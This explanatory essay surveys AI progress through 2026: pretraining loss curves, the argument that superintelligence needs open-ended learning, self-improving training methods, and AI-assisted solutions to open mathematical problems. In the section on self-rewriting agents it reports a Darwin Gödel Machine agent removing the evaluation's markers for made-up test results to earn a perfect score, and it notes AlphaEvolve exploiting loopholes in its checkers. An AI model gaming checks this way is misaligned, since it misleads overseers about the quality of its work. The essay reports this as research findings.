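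Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his company's loss curve on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees with Pachocki that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though the speedup was less clear than OpenAI's. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been nearly flat. The two companies use different test data, so one can compare the shapes of their curves but not the values.

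Kaplan also said that algorithmic progress (better methods) had contributed more than anything else to the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He said some of the 2026 Claude models were the best in the world even though they took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outside estimates of their compute had typically been too high. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test new methods.

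### What loss leaves out

Models can improve greatly while loss stays flat. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. If these are points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as the values suggest, the difference equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. Kaplan likewise noted that large-scale reinforcement learning raised capability scores a great deal but hardly changed loss.

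In 2026, by contrast, loss began to fall much faster, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's own capability index rose faster at that time. In a research note of December 5, METR suggested, only as a possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning before an answer. Both indexes let a model write as much as it needs, so a company could raise its scores for years by improving how its models use long reasoning, then raise them at a similar pace through better pretraining.

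Pachocki links particular levels of loss to new abilities. 自由時報 reports that OpenAI saw important new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once loss fell below 0.8, and the first breakthroughs on open mathematical problems at around 0.76. He expects further advances between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. The loss levels don't explain why these abilities appeared, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Forecasters therefore can't yet use the loss curve to predict when superintelligence will arrive.

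### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

The most consequential explanation is that AI had begun to speed up research on pretraining. Evidence from Anthropic gives this some support. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities there improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR thought AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. But the finding rests on an internal version of the capability index and on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and it concerns another company. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's gains in 2026 mainly to long-term research and computing power, with automation playing a smaller part. He thinks AI could bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as early as 2027. If so, most of its effect is still to come.

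A less dramatic reading is that the results of two years of ordinary human research arrived at once. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, calls this the hypothesis that others have to beat. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a base model code-named Spud as the result of two years of research. Spud dates from about March 2026, just after the bend in METR's chart. If OpenAI's researchers kept finding improvements at a constant speed, but the company went some time without releasing a new large base model that used them, the chart would show a flat line followed by a sudden fall.

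The post combines this with catch-up scaling. It says OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its supply of chips kept growing, so once the company solved the technical problems, it could quickly train a series of larger models on computing power it already had. The dates allow for this, since the post estimates five to six months between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months.

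The size of the jump is also plausible. In the example above, OpenAI's effective compute would have to grow 128-fold a year, or about 38-fold in the nine months from February to November. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute across the industry grows tenfold a year, so a company that fell two years behind could gain a factor of a hundred just by catching up. The 128-fold figure depends on an assumed earlier growth rate, but a backlog could be large enough to explain the acceleration without help from AI.

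GPT-4.5 is further evidence for catch-up scaling. OpenAI released this unusually large model in February 2025, and Mowshowitz notes that it scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did more than a year later. OpenAI could therefore already reach a lower loss by building a larger model. The flat stretch reflects the company's choices as well as its abilities, since it didn't immediately build on GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning was a better use of money at the time, and very large models were slow and expensive to run.

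The shape of the curve may also be partly a measurement artifact, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. Mowshowitz doubts this but mentions two weaknesses in the data. OpenAI has acknowledged that its held-out set is small. The company also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change.

A tokenizer can affect the result because loss is an average per token. Suppose the new tokenizer divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens. A model that predicts the code as well as GPT-4 then has the same total loss spread over fewer tokens, so its average rises from 0.913 to 0.961. Progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 would have to offset that increase before the average fell below GPT-4's. The change could therefore hide some progress during the flat stretch, but it couldn't cause the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI switched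 again, to a tokenizer that produces more tokens.

The choice of test data could have contributed to the fall. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, suggests that some gains in pretraining come from working out how much code to include in the training text. If OpenAI raised the share of code in 2026, its models would predict code better even if they learned nothing new about chemistry or law. But Anthropic also saw a faster fall on different test data, though the effect was weaker, so OpenAI's choice of test data is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

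Delayed research and catch-up scaling together explain the evidence best. They account for the flat period, the timing and the milder change at Anthropic, and are consistent with Pachocki's account of the causes. AI probably contributed too, but the curve alone can't show how much.

The next models will help distinguish between these explanations. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, progress should soon return to roughly its long-run average. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by 0.152, or about 0.041 a year. The table shows when OpenAI would reach the range in which Pachocki expects further advances, starting from the internal model's loss of 0.732 at the time of publication.

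| Pace from November 2026 | Loss of 0.70 | Loss of 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 a year, as since February 2026 | February 2027 | March 2027 |
| 0.041 a year, the average since GPT-4 | September 2027 | February 2028 |
| 0.022 a year, as from 2022 to early 2026 | May 2028 | April 2029 |

If OpenAI has a model at 0.68 by the spring of 2027, a backlog will be less plausible as the whole explanation. If its best model is still above 0.70 at the end of that year, the acceleration was probably temporary.

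### What the records imply about scarce text

According to the records, a shortage of text had not stopped pretraining by 2025. OpenAI's base models improved more in 2026 than in the three years before, and Raschka reads the data as confirmation that pretraining never reached a plateau. OpenAI was able to overcome whatever held it back between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 within months.

Rapid progress in 2026 is compatible with the forecast of Villalobos and colleagues, whose median date for running out of text is 2028. OpenAI could have lowered its loss with a larger model, better methods, more human text or more synthetic text, and the loss curve doesn't show which. A developer can lower loss for a while by adding parameters even when its text has stopped growing. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute. That would show whether each further improvement takes more compute than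 the last, which is the first effect one would expect from a shortage.

OpenAI's test data are a particular problem for this question because they are code. Synthetic data should work best for code, since it is the kind of text that models can most easily produce and programs can most easily check. A company could run out of good human prose and still keep lowering its loss on code. Losses on newly written essays, news reports or scientific papers would be more informative, but neither company has published a separate series for them.

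Kaplan's figures on compute also leave it unclear how close Anthropic is to the limit, because the company has not disclosed how many tokens it trains on per parameter. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 6% of the estimated effective stock. But Patel and Han say that leading companies train on up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as the rule recommends. At 100 times, the same run would use 61%.

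Better methods can postpone the limit if they let a model learn more from the same text, as in the experiments of Kim and colleagues. Methods that mainly find better text, which Patel and Han found accounted for most of the gains up to 2025, don't help in the same way. Kaplan's statement that algorithms drove progress doesn't show which kind of method dominated at Anthropic. To find out, outsiders would need to know how many distinct human-written tokens each model was trained on, how often it saw them, and how much of the remaining text was written by models.

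## The argument that superintelligence needs open-ended learning

Better filtering, repetition and synthetic data help a model learn more from what people have already written. Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2024 that these methods would not be enough for superintelligence. In their view, a superintelligence has to be "open-ended", meaning that it keeps making discoveries, as human science does. They think it will probably gain that ability only by producing and selecting its own experience.

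### A definition based on surprise

Researchers had long described open-ended systems as ones that endlessly produce novel and interesting things, without saying precisely what counts as novel or interesting. Hughes and colleagues tie both words to how well an observer can predict what comes next. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which can be anything from aircraft designs to strategies for a game. An observer learns from the artifacts so far and tries to predict later ones. The notation is as follows:

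- **X_T** is the artifact that the system produces at step *T*.
- **t** is the number of artifacts the observer has learned from when it makes a prediction. It is always smaller than *T*.
- **ℓ(t, T)** is the observer's loss, meaning how badly it predicts X_T after learning from the first *t* artifacts.
- **E[…]** is the average over any randomness in the system.

An open-ended system meets two conditions:

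Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty means that an observer who stops learning will fall behind, because after any artifact there is always a later one that it predicts even worse. Learnability means that seeing more of the sequence always improves the prediction of what is still to come. The simplest pattern that meets both conditions is an expected loss of T − t:

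| Artifacts seen (t) | Loss on artifact 5 | Loss on artifact 6 | Loss on artifact 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The loss rises along each row, showing novelty, and decreases down each column, showing learnability. An observer that keeps up always has a loss of 1 on the next artifact, so it always has more to learn and can still follow what it sees.

Hughes and colleagues compare the observer to a research student reading another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but each paper makes the later ones easier to understand. The student pays attention to the method and ignores the font. Similarly, the loss in the definition counts only the features that the observer wants to predict. The observer must choose the loss before knowing anything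 about the system.

### Noise, an exhausted world and AlphaGo

A television showing random dots fails the novelty condition, even though it seems endlessly unpredictable. The observer can learn that every pattern of dots is equally likely, and after that a frame a year from now is no harder to predict than the next one. If someone instead keeps switching the television to a new, arbitrarily chosen channel, each channel may surprise the observer, but seeing past channels doesn't help predict the next, so the sequence isn't learnable.

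AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world, shows how a system can exhaust its domain. The world has 25 billion task variants, and training favors those from which the agent can learn most. Successive versions of AdA show new skills that an observer would find hard to predict, though seeing earlier versions helps to predict later ones. But novelty levels off after about a month of training, because the tasks are not rich enough and the agent's neural network is too small. Hughes and colleagues call such a system finitely open-ended. They think AdA would almost certainly stop being open-ended with ten times more computing power.

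AlphaGo is the main positive example in this argument. Its artifacts are the strategies it produced by playing against itself during training. They are novel to an expert because they contain moves that human professionals would hardly ever make but that beat the best of them. They are also learnable, because people can improve their results against AlphaGo by studying how it plays. The rules of Go kept the search manageable, but they also limited AlphaGo to discoveries about Go.

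An ordinary language model fails the test for open-endedness for any observer who can model its training data. The data set is fixed, so once the observer has learned its patterns, as the model did, nothing the model writes is new to them. People may still find the model endlessly surprising because no one can remember everything it has learned. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge two complications: companies retrain their models on new data, and a model's output also depends on what it is given to read.

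### From the definition to superintelligence

The case for open-endedness has three steps:

1. A superintelligence must make discoveries that people have not made.
2. A fixed set of human data does not by itself supply an endless stream of such discoveries.
3. The system must therefore generate its own experience and select what to learn from.

In the second step, Hughes and colleagues accept that a suitable data set could exist, since any future superintelligence will have learned from a finite amount of data. But they doubt that anyone could efficiently collect it in advance. Making discoveries depends on reacting to what one has just found, and people seldom record that process fully. Cao and Yang (2026) similarly argue in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that training text shows people using concepts such as entropy but rarely shows anyone inventing one.

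Hughes and colleagues base the third step on the scientific method. A system would form hypotheses, test them against a source of evidence, and add the results to the data it learns from. Reinforcement learning already does part of this, since a model learns from its own attempts.

They also expected the gains from scaling up training on passively collected data to level off soon. That has not happened so far, since pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic was still falling in late 2026. But both companies also used a lot of reinforcement learning and synthetic data, so their progress does not show how far human text alone would have taken them.

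In 2024, Hughes and colleagues thought that the ingredients for general open-ended systems were in place and that only a few steps might remain. Earlier systems had worked only in narrow worlds, because a search through all possible ideas mostly turns up worthless ones. Language models offered a way to narrow the search because they have learned from human writing what people find interesting, can produce sensible variations on an existing idea, and can judge which variations deserve more work. The last two abilities correspond to mutation and selection in evolution. Researchers had already used language models to set tasks for other agents, write their reward functions and criticize their own answers.

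Two years later, Genewein and colleagues at the same company were also fairly optimistic about data. They thought that training on self-generated experience, in simulations and in the real world, might overcome a shortage of text relatively smoothly. They considered it an open question whether simply scaling up open-ended search would be enough for superintelligence.

### Whether "essential" follows

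Hughes and colleagues say a superintelligence need only be unmatched on "a wide range of tasks", which strictly doesn't require discoveries. A system could diagnose illnesses, translate contracts and write software better than anyone without inventing anything. The first step of the argument works better if the standard is nearly all intellectual tasks, because that includes research. Nobody can beat the best scientists at research without finding something new.

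Even then, the discoveries need not be endless. Human scientists work for only a few decades, so a system that made more and better discoveries than any of them for ten years and then stopped would still have been superintelligent. Under the definition, it would be finitely open-ended, like AdA but for longer and in far more fields. A forecaster therefore needs to know how long and in how many fields a system can keep making discoveries, and calling open-endedness "essential" does not answer that.

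The learnability condition causes a different problem. A superintelligence whose results no person could follow would stop being open-ended for human observers, but it would be just as capable. Hughes and colleagues accept that such a system might still count as open-ended in its own judgment. They want people to remain able to learn from it because they consider a system that nobody understands neither safe nor useful. This is a good reason to build a superintelligence that people can learn from, but it doesn't show that people would be able to learn from every superintelligence.

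Open-endedness also isn't enough for superintelligence. A system can keep finding new strategies and still miss simple ones. Hughes and colleagues cite researchers who found ways to beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, with play so simple that amateurs could copy it. A system with many such gaps wouldn't excel at nearly everything, as a superintelligence is meant to.

### Novelty without improvement

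Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that novelty and learnability do not show whether a system is getting better at anything. For example, a running total of coin tosses might start at zero, rise by one for every head and fall by one for every tail. The best prediction of any later total is the current total, and the average squared error of that prediction is the number of tosses in between, T − t. These are the losses in the table above. The totals therefore count as novel and learnable forever, although they contain no discoveries.

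Hughes and colleagues suggest that subtracting an estimate of pure chance from the loss may help in practice. That would exclude the coin tosses, but not a system that keeps inventing intricate and useless games.

Zhu and Van Roy propose to measure useful information instead. They study an agent that repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, in an environment it does not fully know. For each level of reward ρ, they define the "bit-equivalent" as

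B_ρ = the smallest I(θ; A) for which the average reward is at least ρ

Here θ is the unknown facts about the environment, *A* is the agent's choice of action, and I(θ; A) is how much information about those facts the choice reflects. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward, with the bit-equivalent growing in proportion to time.

By this standard, most textbook environments are not open-ended. An agent facing 1,000 slot machines needs at most about ten bits to identify the best one, however long it plays. Zhu and Van Roy construct an open-ended environment that is, in effect, an endless row of switches. Each switch changes the reward by a random amount with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. About 16% of the switches raise the reward, and the agent has to find out which. Knowing the first 100 switches perfectly would add about 8.3 units of reward on average, and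 knowing 200 would add twice as much, so there is always something useful left to learn.

In this environment, a standard method that tries to learn about all the switches at once turns on too many harmful ones, and its expected reward falls without limit. An agent that considers only a fixed number of switches soon stops improving, while one that gradually considers more switches succeeds. This supports the third step of the argument for open-endedness, since a learner needs tasks that grow with its knowledge. But the definition covers only environments that the agent's actions do not change, so we can't yet use it to classify a research laboratory or a language model.

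### What depends on the observer

The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. If a system produces aircraft designs, a mouse can't learn from them, an engineering student can, and an alien with vastly more knowledge finds nothing new in them. An observer who knew the perfect strategy for Go would never find AlphaGo's play novel, while an average player would eventually be unable to learn from it. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts the definition but notes that it makes novelty subjective.

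Hughes and colleagues reply that the question becomes objective once someone has chosen the observer, and researchers can then measure how well people predict a system's output. They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree. This would follow if they all approximated Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that covers every pattern a computer could generate and gives more weight to simpler ones.

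The first reply is convincing, but the second depends on observers with practically unlimited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and shows that for such observers, computation alone can create information. The rules of Go, for example, fit on a page and determine the perfect strategy, so an observer with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from AlphaGo, but human players learn a lot from it because they can't work out the consequences of those rules on their own.

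This weakens the second step of the argument. A system can make endless discoveries from a fixed set of facts if it does enough computation on them, as mathematicians do when they derive theorems from a few axioms. Human text could be the starting material if the system did more than imitate it.

Schaul, who contributed to the 2024 paper, developed this idea in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), which gives three conditions for a system cut off from the outside world to keep improving. The system needs feedback that stays in line with what an outside observer values, experience that covers everything the observer cares about, and enough computing power and memory. If these conditions hold, only the available resources limit the improvement. Schaul thought that no method of training language models in 2024 provided good enough feedback, because human preferences have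 to come from outside the system and a model trained to imitate them can be exploited.

Schaul's example is a system that writes mathematical statements, proves some of them with the help of a proof checker, and stores the useful ones. It continues until it proves the Riemann hypothesis, and the observer then switches it off. Such a system would not have to keep making discoveries forever to prove something that people have failed to prove for over 160 years.

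### In training or in use

Hughes and colleagues say that a language model could in principle recombine concepts in an open-ended way through the text it is given to read, if something outside the model checked whether the results were valid. They therefore do not rule out open-endedness in a released model, whose parameters normally no longer change.

Cao and Yang object that an idea a model has while working on one task is lost when that task ends. They want systems to store new concepts, test them on later problems, discard the useless ones, and eventually train the best into the model itself. Storing concepts doesn't require changing the model's parameters, since an agent can keep them in files. Genewein and colleagues count papers, proofs, software tools and an agent's notes as means of improvement, because each can save later agents from repeating the work. Human knowledge also grows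 mostly this way, since people today know far more than their ancestors did 10,000 years ago, though their brains are much the same.

A system made up of a fixed model, a store of results and a way to check them can therefore be open-ended as a whole, though the fixed model would still limit how far it can go. Hughes and colleagues describe a person who reads harder and harder Wikipedia articles until their memory is full, and who then can't follow an article on the chain rule because they have forgotten what a derivative is. A model that has to look up everything it has discovered since its training could have the same problem. Continual learning might remove that limit, but the definition of open-endedness does not require it.

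### Whether recombining human knowledge might suffice

A model can surpass the people it learned from without any open-ended process. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model to imitate recorded chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. The effect depends on making the model favor its most probable move. Suppose 60% of players find the best move in some position, and the others make various mistakes. A model that always picks the most common move will always play the best move there. Besides this removal of errors, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two other ways a model can surpass the experts it learned from. It can rely on the right expert for each question, or combine what different experts know to answer questions that none of them could.

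Combining knowledge might take a model far beyond the best human knowledge in any one field, though removing errors and choosing the right expert can't. The economist W. Brian Arthur, whom Cao and Yang cite, argues that new technology is largely a recombination of existing components. A set of 10,000 concepts contains about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three, far more than researchers have ever examined.

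Cao and Yang reply that someone first has to invent the concepts. They say that to be worth having, a new concept must shorten the solutions to a family of problems by more, in total, than the length of its own definition. It must also make it possible to solve some problems that were previously too hard to solve in the available time. If 50 problems each take 100 lines to solve, and a concept that takes 200 lines to define cuts each solution to 60, the total, including the definition, falls from 5,000 lines to 3,200. In July 2026, they judged that no existing AI system could both invent concepts in this sense across many fields and revise its own standards for judging them.

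Under their test, inventing and recombining differ less than they seem to. In mathematics, a new concept is usually a short name for a combination of old ones. For example, a prime number is a whole number above one that is divisible only by one and itself. A system can produce such a concept by recombining old ones, but it also has to notice that the combination is useful, keep it, and build on it.

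*NOVA* (2026) describes a related limit, which is that a system can only discover things it has some chance of generating. Human guidance can extend its reach by making other valid results possible. A language model normally gives every possible next token at least a tiny chance, so its practical limit is very small probabilities rather than zero ones. If a model gives each correct token in a 1,000-token proof a probability of one half, it would need about 10³⁰¹ attempts on average to write the whole proof. If a checker could confirm every 20 tokens and the system kept each correct piece, it would need about a million attempts per piece, or some 50 million in total.

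The example is idealized, because nobody can check most proofs in such small pieces, but it shows why selection matters so much. A system that only recombines human knowledge could plausibly make superhuman discoveries within a decade if it could recognize useful intermediate results. A proof checker can confirm that such a result is correct, but not that it is worth keeping. Cao and Yang consider judging its worth the harder half of the problem, because the value of a new concept may only become clear once people have used it to ask questions they could not have asked before.

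## Systems that learn from problems they generate themselves

If a program can check a model's answers, developers can train the model on its own attempts without new human text. Some systems also write the problems they learn from. How far each method can go depends mostly on what its checker can measure.

### Attempt, check, reward, update

The simplest method uses problems with known answers, such as competition mathematics, or programming jobs that come with automatic tests. DeepSeek published a widely copied version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each training step has four parts:

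1. The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, for example 16.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one.
3. Each correct solution gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. The algorithm then works out how far each solution was above or below the group's average.
4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in above-average solutions become more probable and those in below-average ones less so.

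The number that controls the last step is called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58, so when successes are rare, each one has more effect than each failure.

DeepSeek applied this method to a pretrained model without showing it any worked solutions. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The reward depended only on the answer and its format, but the model's solutions became longer because it checked its work and tried other approaches more often.

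The method works poorly on problems that are much too hard. If all 16 solutions fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. This happens 98% of the time for a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts. The model also learns nothing from problems that it always solves. A developer therefore needs a steady supply of problems at the edge of the model's ability, and people write those slowly too.

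### A model that sets its own tasks

AlphaGo avoided this shortage by playing against itself, since its opponent improved as fast as it did. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a language model that acts as both teacher and student. As teacher, the model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. As student, it sees part of this and has to work out the missing output, a possible input, or the program itself. Running the code shows whether the answer is right.

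The teacher's reward depends on *s*, the share of attempts in which the student succeeds:

teacher's reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The teacher gets a reward of 0.875 for a task that the student solves once in eight attempts, and no reward for an impossible task. The teacher therefore learns to write tasks that are hard but solvable.

A model with 7 billion parameters started from one trivial program and raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics scores improved more than its coding scores, although it trained only on coding tasks. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training, since the model had already learned from human text in pretraining.

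The teacher's reward measures only difficulty, so it does not discourage problems that are hard but teach little, such as following a program that scrambles a word in twelve arbitrary steps. The method also needs code that a computer can run to check the answers. *R-Zero* (2025) tried self-set mathematics questions without such a check and treated the model's most common answer as correct. As the questions got harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%, so the model was learning from more and more mistakes.

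### Evolving programs

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to search for better programs without retraining the model. A person supplies a starting program and a scoring function. The system then repeatedly picks promising programs from a database, uses the model to change them, runs the new versions and stores the good ones, so improvements build up in the database.

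AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers). The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and works for complex numbers. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

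Evolution of this kind needs a score that rises in small steps. A program that packs circles slightly more tightly gets a slightly better score, but half a proof may score zero. The system also exploits gaps in the scoring function. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes applying it to 67 problems. It sometimes found loopholes, for instance where the checker tested a condition at only a limited number of points.

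*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) removes one of AlphaEvolve's limits by training the model while it works on a single problem. For a few hundred dollars per problem, an openly available model improved on AlphaEvolve's result for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It also wrote programs for graphics chips that ran up to twice as fast as the best earlier ones. Like AlphaEvolve, the method needs a graded score, and the model is trained only for the one problem.

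### Agents that rewrite their own code

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets a coding agent rewrite the software that manages its language model's tools and instructions. The system picks an agent from an archive, has it modify its own code, tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. Weaker versions are kept because they sometimes have better descendants.

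After 80 rounds, the best agent could repair 50% of the real software faults in a benchmark, up from 20% at the start. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to compare several possible repairs before choosing one. A single run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

The language model never changed, so the agents could only make better use of the intelligence they already had. Agents could also exploit the benchmark. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues rewarded agents for no longer making up results for tests they had not run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluation used to detect made-up results.

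### The "Era of Experience"

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, turned this line of research into a general forecast. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people can make a system competent in many fields but can't take it past the limits of human knowledge. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, in four ways that differ from the usual training of language models:

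- They would learn over months or years instead of in short, separate conversations.
- They would act in the world through computers, instruments and robots, and observe what happens.
- Their rewards would come from measured results, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam marks, instead of a person's opinion of the answer.
- They would plan by predicting the consequences of their actions, and might reason in ways that don't resemble human thought.

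The main example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more. A proof checker could verify each attempt immediately with very little computation. An agent that gives health advice would have to wait months for each result, and could not safely try a million kinds of bad advice first. The essay's forecast therefore applies best where a simulator or checker can replace real-world trials. Human text has also remained more useful than the essay might suggest, since pretraining was still improving in late 2026.

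### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Silver and Sutton's thesis assumes that a model can gain new abilities by learning from its own attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this assumption by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds, before and after reinforcement learning.

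The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already produce, and less likely to produce some others.

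For example, a model might have a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set before training, then a 90% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest afterward.

| Attempts per problem | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

One reply is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in the American competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if the reasoning was also correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the original at every number of attempts they tested. But Yue and colleagues checked some solutions by hand and found that the original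 models reasoned correctly at least once on most of the hard problems they examined. Guessing probably explains some, but not all, of their result.

Others thought the training had been too short. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded every time on some puzzles that the original model never solved, no matter how many times it tried. The gains were smallest where the original model had already been good, which is consistent with both sides of the dispute.

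Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented simple operations on text, taught a model each one separately, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks that combined two of them. The model could then combine three or more. Since the operations were invented, it could not have learned the combinations in pretraining. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a new skill built from old ones.

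For long problems, the difference between reliability and ability almost disappears. If a proof takes 200 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed about once in seven. A mathematician would see a theorem that nobody could get from the model before, even if Yue and colleagues might say that the model had only become more reliable. Their experiments used fairly small models and a few hundred attempts, so they are weak evidence about what the largest systems can do after much more training.

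### Open mathematical problems in 2026

The strongest evidence that AI can exceed the knowledge it was trained on comes from mathematics. In 2026, work with AI settled four famous problems, two of them with counterexamples.

In 1946, Erdős posed the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A straight row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a well-chosen grid gives somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that for any fixed δ above zero, every arrangement would have fewer than n^(1+δ) pairs for large enough *n*. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the mathematician Tim Gowers observed that the model had used "highly non-trivial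 mathematics produced by humans", but he still thought that no human should get credit for the solution.

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a point's coordinates into new ones by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the original. By July 2026, work with Anthropic's model Fable had produced a counterexample that refutes the conjecture in three or more dimensions. Any counterexample must send two different points to the same place, so a reader can confirm it by calculating the determinant and checking that two given points have the same output. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that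 this one was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The model must therefore have narrowed the search a great deal.

#### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down had been an open question for about 90 years and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations no longer give a smooth solution, in finite time. After hearing rumors on September 1 that others had resolved two of the prize problems, the company had set a team of AI agents to work on all the open ones. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account that the agents had a solution about 88 hours after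 they started, and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to turn it into a formal proof that a computer could check.

How much the agents found on their own is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for almost a year, using models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and had a breakthrough on August 15. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts they had entered into its coding tool. According to Willison, OpenAI told Buckmaster that the model had not looked up user data, but did not answer his question about training. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

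Both teams also had human work to build on. Tao (2026) explains that Buckmaster and Alpöge extended a strategy of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The strategy starts from a flow with a known solution and repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying waves. The slower motion amplifies each wave exponentially until it dominates, and then the next, finer wave takes over. Their September results covered several fluid equations, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, but the results required a smooth outside force.

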